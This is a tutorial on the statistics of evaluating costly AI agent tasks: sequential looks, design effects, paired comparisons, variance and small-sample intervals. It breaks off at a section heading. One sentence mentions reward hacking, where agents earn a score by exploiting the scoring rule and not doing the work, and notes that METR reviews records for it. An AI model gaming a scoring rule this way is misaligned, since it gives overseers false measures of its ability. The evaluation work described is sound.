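# Sequential and adaptive designs for evaluating AI agents when each episode is costly

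## What a long agent evaluation costs, and why repeated looking misleads

In a sequential design, the investigator examines the results at intervals and may stop collecting data before the planned maximum. In an adaptive design, the investigator may also use the results so far to change the rest of the study, for instance by giving more trials to one option than to another. Statisticians developed many of these designs for clinical trials. The designs now matter for evaluating AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out work over many steps. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents on tasks so long that every attempt takes hours of computing and costs a meaningful amount of money. An evaluator on a limited budget would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. However, ordinary significance tests assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts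 in advance, and their stated error rates are wrong when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop.

### Episodes, tasks and evaluations

A task is a problem with a fixed starting state and a scoring rule. For example, the starting state might be a software repository with a bug, and the scoring rule might be whether the repair passes a set of hidden tests. An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to scored outcome. An evaluation is a set of episodes used to draw a conclusion about one or more agents. Many researchers call an episode a "rollout", and the meaning of "run" varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, uses "run" to mean a single episode. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, uses it to mean one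 agent's pass through every task in a benchmark.

An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of action and response. Both affect the cost of an evaluation.

It is hard to reduce the cost of a long task by splitting it into pieces. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and cannot be trivially split. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, but debugging a complex system is one long task if each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The evaluator has to pay for the whole sequence and may get only a single success or failure from it.

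### What evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests many agents under the same conditions. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), reported 21,730 episodes with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. The average was about $1.84 per episode, but the cost varies widely. At September 2025 prices, a million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scaffolds widen the gap further, and a more expensive agent does not always score higher. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, Hugging Face compared an agent that cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy with one that cost $171 and reached 42%.

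Costs rise steeply when the tasks resemble research. In OpenAI's PaperBench benchmark, agents must replicate 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch, one per episode, and each episode uses a graphics processor for 12 hours. Hugging Face estimates that an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model used $400 of model calls per paper and that an automated judge added $66 for grading, so one pass through the benchmark costs about $9,500. MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 past data-science competitions for 24 hours each, costs about $5,500 a pass. The table divides such totals by the number of episodes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and token prices change quickly, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

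| Evaluation | Episodes | Total cost | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, all models and benchmarks | 21,730 | about $40,000 | about $1.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs), one pass | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | $0.08 to $32 |
| RE-Bench (research engineering), one pass | 7 | $140 to $840 | $20 to $120 |
| MLE-bench, one pass | 75 | about $5,500 | about $73 |
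| PaperBench, one pass | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 |

Most of these sums cover one attempt per task. Eight attempts per task would raise the leaderboard's cost to roughly $320,000 and the cost of testing a single agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. Evaluators can't save much by dropping tasks, either. Researchers found that they could cut the computing for older benchmarks of short questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. Hugging Face estimates that the best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

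Running a single agent benchmark serially can also take weeks. Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours by spreading the episodes over hundreds of virtual machines. Running episodes in parallel doesn't lower their total cost, however, and an evaluator who launches them all at once commits the whole budget before seeing any results.

METR's evaluation process typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though episodes run in parallel. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The staff first choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures on a small development set. They then launch six independent episodes on each task of a larger test set, about 1,000 episodes in all, each with a limit on tokens and time. These should finish in about a day, but the staff have to restart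 episodes when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards they search the records for reward hacking, where an agent earns the score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the work, and several people review the suspect cases.

Even a thousand episodes can measure an agent's ability poorly, because few of them involve the hardest tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which tightened its estimates. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. (The method for computing such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations.) Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the width to the shortage of very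 long tasks and to a suite that the best models had nearly exhausted. Sparse data also make the choice of analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, its estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. Since 8 May 2026, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that would probably take a person much longer, and some with less clearly defined goals. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Such scoring takes staff time as well as tokens,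 so longer and more realistic tasks will probably raise the cost of an episode even where model calls get cheaper.

### How many episodes a fixed comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two agents. Agent A's true success rate is 50% and agent B's is 70%, but the evaluator does not know this. Each episode costs $100, which is between the costs for MLE-bench and PaperBench in the table above.

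The evaluator first has to choose the estimand, the exact quantity the evaluation is meant to measure. Here it is the difference between the two agents' mean success rates over a stated population of tasks, with one attempt at each task. The result depends on this choice. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Hugging Face cites a success rate that drops from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight attempts. Both figures are valid, but a company that lets an agent handle refunds unattended probably cares more about the second.

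The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same success rate. To test it, the evaluator divides the observed difference in success rates by its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that difference. If this ratio, z, is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the evaluator declares a difference. When the null hypothesis is true, chance alone produces a ratio that extreme in 5% of evaluations. This 5% is the false positive rate, and its permitted maximum is α. The test is two-sided because the evaluator would report a difference in either direction, and each direction contributes 2.5 percentage points to the false positive rate.

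Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists. Investigators commonly ask for 80%. For α = 0.05 and 80% power, the number of episodes per agent is approximately

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

where p_A and p_B are the true success rates. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single outcome that can only be success or failure, so the square bracket divided by n is the variance of the observed difference. The first factor sets how many standard errors must separate the true difference from zero. It takes 1.960 of them to reach the threshold, and a further 0.842 so that 80% of the possible results fall beyond the threshold and only 20% fall short. With the rates of the example,

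n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90.3

which rounds up to 91 episodes per agent, 182 in all, at a cost of $18,200.

Small differences are very expensive to detect because the difference is squared in the denominator. If B's true rate were 60%, the evaluator would need 385 episodes per agent, costing $77,000 in total. If it were 55%, the evaluator would need 1,562 per agent, costing more than $312,000. An evaluation with 20 episodes per agent costs $4,000, but its power to detect the original 20-point difference is only about 26%, so the evaluator would miss a real improvement of that size about three times in four.

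The formula assumes that every episode uses a freshly drawn task, which makes the outcomes independent. This is often impossible for long tasks. PaperBench has 20 papers, and METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so neither could provide 91 fresh tasks of that length for even one agent. Evaluators therefore run repeated episodes on the same tasks, which generally provide less information about the population of tasks than episodes on fresh tasks do.

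A fixed sample can also be far too large. If B's true success rate had been 90%, about 17 episodes per agent would have given the same power, for $3,400. An evaluator committed to 91 episodes per agent would spend another $14,800 on a nearly settled question. Evaluators are therefore tempted to check the results as they come in.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Now suppose the null hypothesis is true and both agents succeed half the time. The evaluator still plans 91 episodes per agent but analyzes the results at five equally spaced points, including the end, and applies the ordinary 5% test each time. After 18 episodes per agent, A has 6 successes and B has 12. The ratio z is 2.0, just past the threshold. The evaluator stops, having spent $3,600, and reports success rates of 33% and 67%, although the true rate for both agents is 50%.

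The chance of such an accident is about 5% at any single look, but the chance that it happens in at least one of several looks is higher. The following table gives this higher chance for equally spaced looks at large samples. The last column shows what it would be if each look used entirely separate data.

| Number of looks | False positive rate | If the looks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
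| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

With two looks, z crosses the threshold at the halfway point in 5% of evaluations and lies beyond it at the end in 5%. The two groups overlap because the second analysis includes all the data from the first, but the overlap is only about 1.7% of evaluations, so the overall false alarm rate is 5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3%. About two thirds of the false alarms at halfway would therefore have disappeared if the evaluator had continued to the end, but stopping preserves them. Nothing offsets this, since an evaluation that falls short of significance at halfway continues and can still produce a false alarm at the end.

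With unlimited looks, the false positive rate approaches 100%. If the looks come after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes per agent, 99% of the data at each later look are new, so the results are almost independent. Each look has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of avoiding one at every look shrinks toward zero as the looks continue. More data make the estimated difference more accurate, but the standard error also shrinks, and their ratio keeps fluctuating. Limited budgets keep real evaluations well away from this extreme, but someone who refreshes a dashboard after each episode can easily make 50 looks.

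The same inflation can arise without any plan to look early. Suppose an evaluator finishes the intended sample, finds a result just short of significance, and pays for more episodes. An evaluator who doubles the sample whenever the first result is not significant, then tests again at 5%, is using the two-look procedure in the table. The error rate is then 8%, even if the report mentions only the final sample size.

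Forbidding evaluators to look during a run would be a poor remedy. Kapoor and colleagues found data leakage in one of their scaffolds only after spending a significant amount on its episodes, and they had to discard the results. Inspecting the logs earlier might have saved some of that money. Checking for broken tasks or faulty software does not in itself raise the false positive rate, if evaluators apply the same checks to both agents and ignore which one is ahead. Looking becomes a problem when evaluators use the comparison between agents to decide whether to continue, but still apply the threshold for a single analysis.

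This problem first arose in clinical trials, because patients join over months or years and the outcomes of the early ones are known long before the last have enrolled. Investigators looked at early results to limit harm as well as cost, since every further patient given a plainly worse treatment is harmed. Statisticians developed group-sequential tests, which allow a few planned looks with stricter thresholds, and sequential tests that remain valid after every observation. They also developed response-adaptive randomization, which shifts patients toward the treatment that seems to be working. There are also exact methods for trials with very few patients, and rules for trials that measure several outcomes at once.

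## Where the variation in agent scores comes from

The sample sizes in the previous section assumed a new task for every episode. If evaluators repeat tasks instead, they lose information, and how much depends on where the variation in scores comes from.

### Tasks, episodes, environments and scorers

If an evaluator tested the same agent twice, the two scores would probably differ. The second evaluation might draw easier tasks. Even on the same task, the agent might succeed in one episode and fail in the next, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. The environment can also change, such as when a website responds slowly or a provider limits the number of requests. The scorer may grade similar work differently, particularly if it is a language model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "data noise" for variation due to the choice of questions and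 "prediction noise" for variation between repeated answers to one question.

Running more episodes averages out only the errors that vary independently from one episode to the next. If one lenient model grades every episode, scores stay too high no matter how many episodes are run. On MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributed more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score to differences between the models used as judges. This figure probably doesn't carry over to coding agents graded by hidden software tests, which leave much less room for judgment. It is more relevant to benchmarks such as PaperBench, where a model does the grading.

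The scaffold is a further source of variation if the evaluator wants to rank models rather than complete agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably the benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rank complete agents and models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, because most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. In what follows, the estimand is the success rate of a complete agent.

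### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose an evaluator runs m episodes on each of T randomly drawn tasks. Let σ_b² be the variance of the agent's true success rate between tasks, and σ_w² the average variance between episodes on the same task. Environmental and scoring noise that changes from episode to episode is part of σ_w². The variance of the agent's mean score is then

Var = σ_b² / T + σ_w² / (Tm)

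More episodes per task shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. Writing σ² for the total variance of a single outcome, σ_b² + σ_w², gives an equivalent formula:

Var = (σ² / Tm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance that Tm independent episodes would have. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repeating tasks inflates that variance. If ρ is 0, all tasks are equally hard, and repeating a task gives as much information as running a new one. If ρ is 1, all episodes on a task have the same result, so repeating it adds no information.

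METR's published results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of ρ. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success on each mixed task. The overall success rate is then 50%, so the total variance of an outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within a task is 0.25 for the mixed third and zero for the others, or 0.083 on average. The remaining 0.167 lies between tasks, so ρ = 0.167 / 0.25 ≈ 0.67. With METR's usual six episodes per task, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.67 ≈ 4.3, so six episodes on one task provide as much information as 6 / 4.3 ≈ 1.4 independent episodes. Even an unlimited number of episodes on one task would provide only as much as 1 / ρ = 1.5 independent episodes.

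The coin-flip assumption is a simplification. If success rates on the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ would be 0.78 and six episodes on a task would be worth 1.2 independent episodes. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a 53% chance of six successes in a row, so some of the "always" tasks probably have true success rates below 100%, which would lower ρ.

Other measurements fall in a similar range. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran 64 episodes per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the hardest level, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o with search, which answered 6.6% correctly, and 0.63 for GPT-5 with search, which answered 44.2% correctly. On the two easier levels, ρ ranged from 0.56 to 0.77. Since ρ depends on the agent and the mix of tasks, a value from one evaluation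 is only a starting guess for another.

Ignoring ρ can make a result look far more precise than it is. A common formula for the standard error divides p(1 − p) by the total number of episodes and takes the square root. With ρ = 0.67 and six episodes per task, the true standard error for a population of tasks is about twice as large. In the comparison of agents A and B, the evaluator needed 91 independent episodes per agent. At six episodes per task, they would need 66 tasks per agent, or 792 episodes in all, which would cost $79,200 instead of $18,200. With only 20 tasks per agent, an evaluator could never get more information than 30 independent episodes per agent would provide, however many times they repeated each task.

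### When to buy tasks and when to buy episodes

If the tasks already exist and each episode costs the same, the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible with one episode on each. For a fixed total of Tm episodes, the term σ_w² / (Tm) stays the same, while σ_b² / T falls as T grows. Repeating tasks makes sense only when the evaluator has run out of new ones or wants to measure consistency on a single task.

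Building a long task can cost more than running it, however, since someone has to write it, set up its environment and check its scoring. Let k be the cost of building a task and c the cost of an episode. A budget C then pays for T = C / (k + mc) tasks, and substituting this into the variance gives

Var = (k + mc)(σ_b² + σ_w² / m) / C

When the product is multiplied out, only mcσ_b² and kσ_w² / m depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

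m = √[(k / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Suppose a task costs $2,000 to build, an episode costs $100 and ρ is 0.67. The best m is then √(20 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2. The table below compares this case with one where the tasks already exist. The standard errors are in percentage points, for an agent that succeeds half the time.

| Episodes per task | Existing tasks, $12,000 for episodes | Standard error | New tasks, up to $46,000 in total | Standard error |
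|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 tasks | 4.6 | 21 tasks | 10.9 |
| 3 | 40 tasks | 7.0 | 20 tasks | 9.9 |
| 6 | 20 tasks | 9.5 | 17 tasks | 10.3 |
| 20 | 6 tasks | 16.9 | 11 tasks | 12.5 |

With new tasks, one to six episodes per task give nearly the same precision, so a poor guess at ρ does little harm. If ten agents will eventually attempt each $2,000 task, the task costs $200 per agent, and the best number of episodes per task, m, falls to 1.

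### How much scores vary between repeated passes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the chance variation within tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to test three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens). They ran each of the 12 combinations through the full benchmark ten times, for 60,000 episodes in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. An improvement of two or three points measured from a single pass could therefore be due to chance.

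Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most probable token, did not reduce the variation in any combination. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points. Rounding in parallel computation and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model picks. The setting also changed what the evaluation measured, since one agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

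Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine passes, or 4,500 episodes, per agent. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes. Every pass used the same 500 tasks, so these figures leave out the uncertainty about how the agents would do on other tasks.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of this missing part. One agent solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The within-task variance is therefore about 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11. This is half the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23, so ρ is roughly 0.5. If the tasks are a random sample of software repairs, a single pass has a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten passes cost ten times as much and reduce the standard error only to 1.6 points.

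### Early divergence in long workflows

Variation within a task can be much larger when the work is long. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 office workflows that run on 23 real business applications and average more than 100 steps. An agent earns points at weighted checkpoints, such as creating an invoice with the right amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one workflow about a staff grievance three times and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the points. The testers reset the applications to the same state before each attempt, so the starting state does not explain the gap.

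Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to early choices that the agent cannot easily undo. An agent might open a different application first, or misread a form and spend 50 steps on it, leaving too few to finish. If this is right, the randomness within a long episode does not average out, because one early choice affects everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a similar case in software repair. The agent's output in two episodes matched for 93 tokens, and then it worded its next thought differently. In one episode it went on to search a single file and failed, while in the other it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

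These cases make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how often it holds. Two long texts will nearly always differ early on, whether or not the first difference matters. A stronger test would restart many episodes from saved points and measure how the chance of success changes from one point to the next.

### The uncertainty from METR's task sample

In March 2026 METR concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. The tasks in its enlarged suite belonged to only about 80 families of similar tasks. METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then episodes within each task, and recalculates the time horizon. The spread of the results over many repetitions approximates the uncertainty from all three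 levels. Redrawing single episodes as if they were independent would give intervals that are far too narrow.

A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the change came from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

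The method of analysis had a smaller but still noticeable effect. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent time horizons by up to 35%. The standard curve is also oddly sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Errors in the human completion times add more uncertainty, and correcting for them might lower that model's time horizon by 25% to 40%. Most of these alternative estimates fell within the published interval, which was very wide.

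### Lowering the variance before any adaptation

The simplest way to make a comparison more precise is to run both agents on the same tasks. The evaluator subtracts A's score from B's on each task and analyzes the differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels. The variance of a paired difference is

σ_D² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r σ_A σ_B

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two agents' outcomes and r is the correlation between their outcomes on the same task. Pairing cannot cancel chance within an episode. If ρ is 0.67 for both agents and their true success rates have a correlation of 0.75 across tasks, r is only 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5. The next table applies these values to agents A and B, with success rates of 50% and 70%, for 80% power. It leaves out the cost of building tasks.

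| Design | Different tasks | Episodes in all | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh task for every episode | 182 | 182 | $18,200 |
| Separate tasks for each agent, 6 episodes on each | 132 | 792 | $79,200 |
| Same tasks, 1 episode per agent on each | 46 | 92 | $9,200 |
| Same tasks, 6 episodes per agent on each | 21 | 252 | $25,200 |

Pairing halves the cost when there are many tasks. It also makes the comparison possible with about 20 tasks, although the normal approximation behind these numbers is rough for so few tasks.

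The gain on real data is similar. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models on ordinary question sets, and a paired analysis reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Agents whose outcomes vary more between episodes will gain less. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the output of a standard sample-size calculator by 1 − r. Several calculators return the number of questions per model for an unpaired comparison, and this shortcut then gives only about half the number that a paired comparison needs.

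When tasks are similar, a large sample helps less, even in a paired comparison. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. The set was too small to detect four of the nine gaps between neighbours with 80% power. Allowing for correlation within subjects raised this to six. For one pair, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621. The intraclass correlation of the differences was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect above 30. Families of agent tasks are much smaller, but their members may be far more alike.

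Repeated episodes can still improve a paired comparison by averaging out an unlucky score. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. After a single pass, one led by 0.054, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times, averaged the repeats, and analyzed the five paired differences. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the 0.300 advantage disappeared.

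Stratifying means dividing the population of tasks into groups, or strata, and drawing a fixed number from each. Suppose half the tasks are short, with an 80% success rate, and half are long, with a 20% success rate. A random sample may contain too many short tasks by chance, and drawing half the sample from each group prevents this. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, so stratifying reduces the variance of the estimated success rate by 36%. The analysis must also keep the strata separate. For example, *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design in physics, redraws 16 design tasks and 10 reimplementation tasks separately in its bootstrap. Evaluators can also draw unequal numbers from the strata if they weight the results to match the population.

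An evaluator can also adjust for task difficulty after the run. Suppose a new agent attempts 50 tasks from a benchmark of 500, and earlier agents averaged 40% on those 50 but 45% on all 500, so the sample was slightly harder than the full benchmark. If the new agent's success rate on a task tends to rise by 0.8 points for each point that the earlier agents scored, the evaluator adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the new agent's score. With a correlation of 0.6 between the earlier results and the new outcomes, this removes about 0.6² = 36% of the variance. The evaluator should choose the adjustment before seeing the new results, because trying several and keeping the one that gives the highest score would bias the result. Researchers who test game-playing agents correct for lucky cards or dice in a similar way.

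### Partial credit can change the estimand

A pass-or-fail score treats an agent that nearly finished the same as one that never started. Partial credit distinguishes them and often has a smaller variance. A pass-or-fail outcome with a mean of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, whereas scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the same mean and a variance of 0.083. If the difference between two agents' mean scores stayed the same, an evaluator would need a third as many independent episodes to detect it equally reliably.

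However, the difference between agents may change with the measure, because average progress and the rate of finished tasks are separate estimands. In the results of Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest checkpoint score, 43.9%, but passed every checkpoint on only 3.8% of tasks. The two measures can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 earned 43.8% of the points and GPT-5.4 only 37.0%, yet GPT-5.5 fully completed 1.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 3.8%. These rates correspond to only two and four tasks, so chance could explain the reversal. Still, a company that needs finished invoices would learn little from the checkpoint score, even though it is more precise.

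Checkpoints within an episode are also far from independent. In one workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as a person instead of a company. That checkpoint was worth one point out of 33, but the error caused four later checks to fail, for a total loss of ten points. The evaluator should therefore count each episode as one observation, however many checkpoints it contains. If full completion is what matters, it should remain the main outcome, and partial credit can help explain the failures.

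### Profit, cost and damage

Success rates are easy to handle in one respect, because no single episode can count for more than one success or failure. Profit, cost and damage have no such limit. Suppose a purchasing agent earns $100 in 99% of episodes and loses $20,000 in the remaining 1%. On average, it loses $101 per episode. An evaluator who runs 20 independent episodes has an 82% chance of seeing no loss, and would then calculate a mean profit of $100 with a standard error of zero. The true standard deviation is about $2,000, so estimating the mean with a standard error of $50 would take 1,600 episodes, or $160,000 if each episode costs $100 to run.

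The problem is worse when extreme losses are common enough to make the variance infinite, as happens when the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1 / x^1.5. The mean loss is still finite, but the usual standard error stays unstable however many episodes are run. With this distribution, halving the typical error of the estimated mean takes about eight times as many episodes, instead of the usual four.

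The median is much more stable than the mean, but it measures a different quantity. The purchasing agent's median result is a profit of $100, which would mislead anyone who has to pay for the losses. Taking logarithms or dropping the most extreme episodes changes the estimand in similar ways. An evaluator can instead cap each loss at a stated amount, which is reasonable if the deployed agent will have an enforced spending limit at that amount. Otherwise the report should also list the losses above the cap.

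For such outcomes, it often helps to analyze how often something goes wrong separately from how large the result is. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, for agents that operate specialist scientific models. They recorded whether an episode finished, whether its score cleared a minimum, and how close it came to a reference score. On a task of estimating distances to galaxies, 76% of episodes finished, and 54% of those failed to clear the minimum of 0.25. The finished episodes had a mean score of −0.109, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and there is no lower limit. The mean alone would not show that nearly half of them cleared the minimum. For the purchasing agent, the two quantities are the 1% chance of a loss and the size of that loss, and 20 episodes are too few to estimate either.

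## Drawing valid conclusions from a few episodes

The sample size calculations so far relied on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution. With ten or twenty episodes, this approximation can be badly wrong. Better methods exist for success rates, and most take one extra line of code. The examples below use a new task for every episode unless noted otherwise.

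### Intervals for one success rate

Suppose agent B succeeds in 9 of 10 episodes. The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.095, so the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, although no success rate can exceed 1. If B had succeeded in all ten, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Both problems arise because the formula uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true one, so a lucky sample near 100% makes chance variation look small.

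The Wilson interval instead calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate p, and keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. For example, if the true rate were 0.6, the standard error would be 0.155. The observed 0.9 is 1.94 standard errors away, so 0.6 stays in. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of episodes and z = 1.96, the limits are

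[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval does not use the normal approximation. For 9 successes in 10 episodes, its lower limit is the success rate p at which 9 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, so 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025. Its upper limit is the success rate at which 9 or fewer would have that probability, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025.

A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before any episodes are run. The simplest prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, after s successes in n episodes, the posterior, or updated distribution, is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right.

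The table shows each interval for 9 successes in 10 episodes. It also shows each interval's coverage with ten episodes at three possible true success rates. Coverage is the share of evaluations in which the interval contains the true rate.

| Method | Interval for 9 in 10 | Coverage if the true rate is 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.71 to 1.09 | 89% | 84% | 65% |
| Wilson | 0.60 to 0.98 | 98% | 92% | 93% |
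| Clopper–Pearson | 0.555 to 0.997 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.59 to 0.98 | 98% | 92% | 93% |

At a true rate of 90%, the usual interval fails mostly because the agent has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten episodes, which gives an interval of zero width. The coverage of the other methods isn't exactly 95% because ten episodes can produce only 11 different success counts. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so its intervals are wider.

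### What simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson and beta intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, and the paper recommends these two methods for a single success rate.

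This comparison somewhat favours the beta interval, because the simulated rates came from the uniform distribution it uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%. The beta intervals were then too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual interval.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods while building evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The simulations used 12 success rates from 2% to 98%. With 15 episodes, average coverage was 69% for the usual interval, 96% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. Wilson's lowest coverage in any setting was 91%. In random subsets of real benchmark results, the usual interval's coverage was 85% with 15 items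 and 95% with 100. The usual interval therefore falls short mainly with small samples and at success rates near 0 or 100%. But Bowyer and colleagues argue that an evaluator can't easily tell in advance when a sample is large enough, and that the better methods take a fraction of a second to compute.

Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For scores with partial credit, the package calculates an interval on a log-odds scale, using a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96, and converts the limits back to the original scale. With 15 items, these intervals contained the true mean 95% of the time, compared with 88% for intervals calculated directly from the scores.

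Both papers prefer the Wilson interval to the exact Clopper–Pearson interval because the exact one is, on average, wider than necessary. This is a good reason when comparing prototypes. But an interval with good average coverage can still fall short at the particular success rate that matters, so an evaluator who has to certify that an agent exceeds a safety threshold might reasonably accept the wider interval because its coverage is guaranteed at every rate. The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items. An exact interval is still valid with so few, but for 9 successes in 10 it is 44 percentage points wide.

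### Exact tests for two agents

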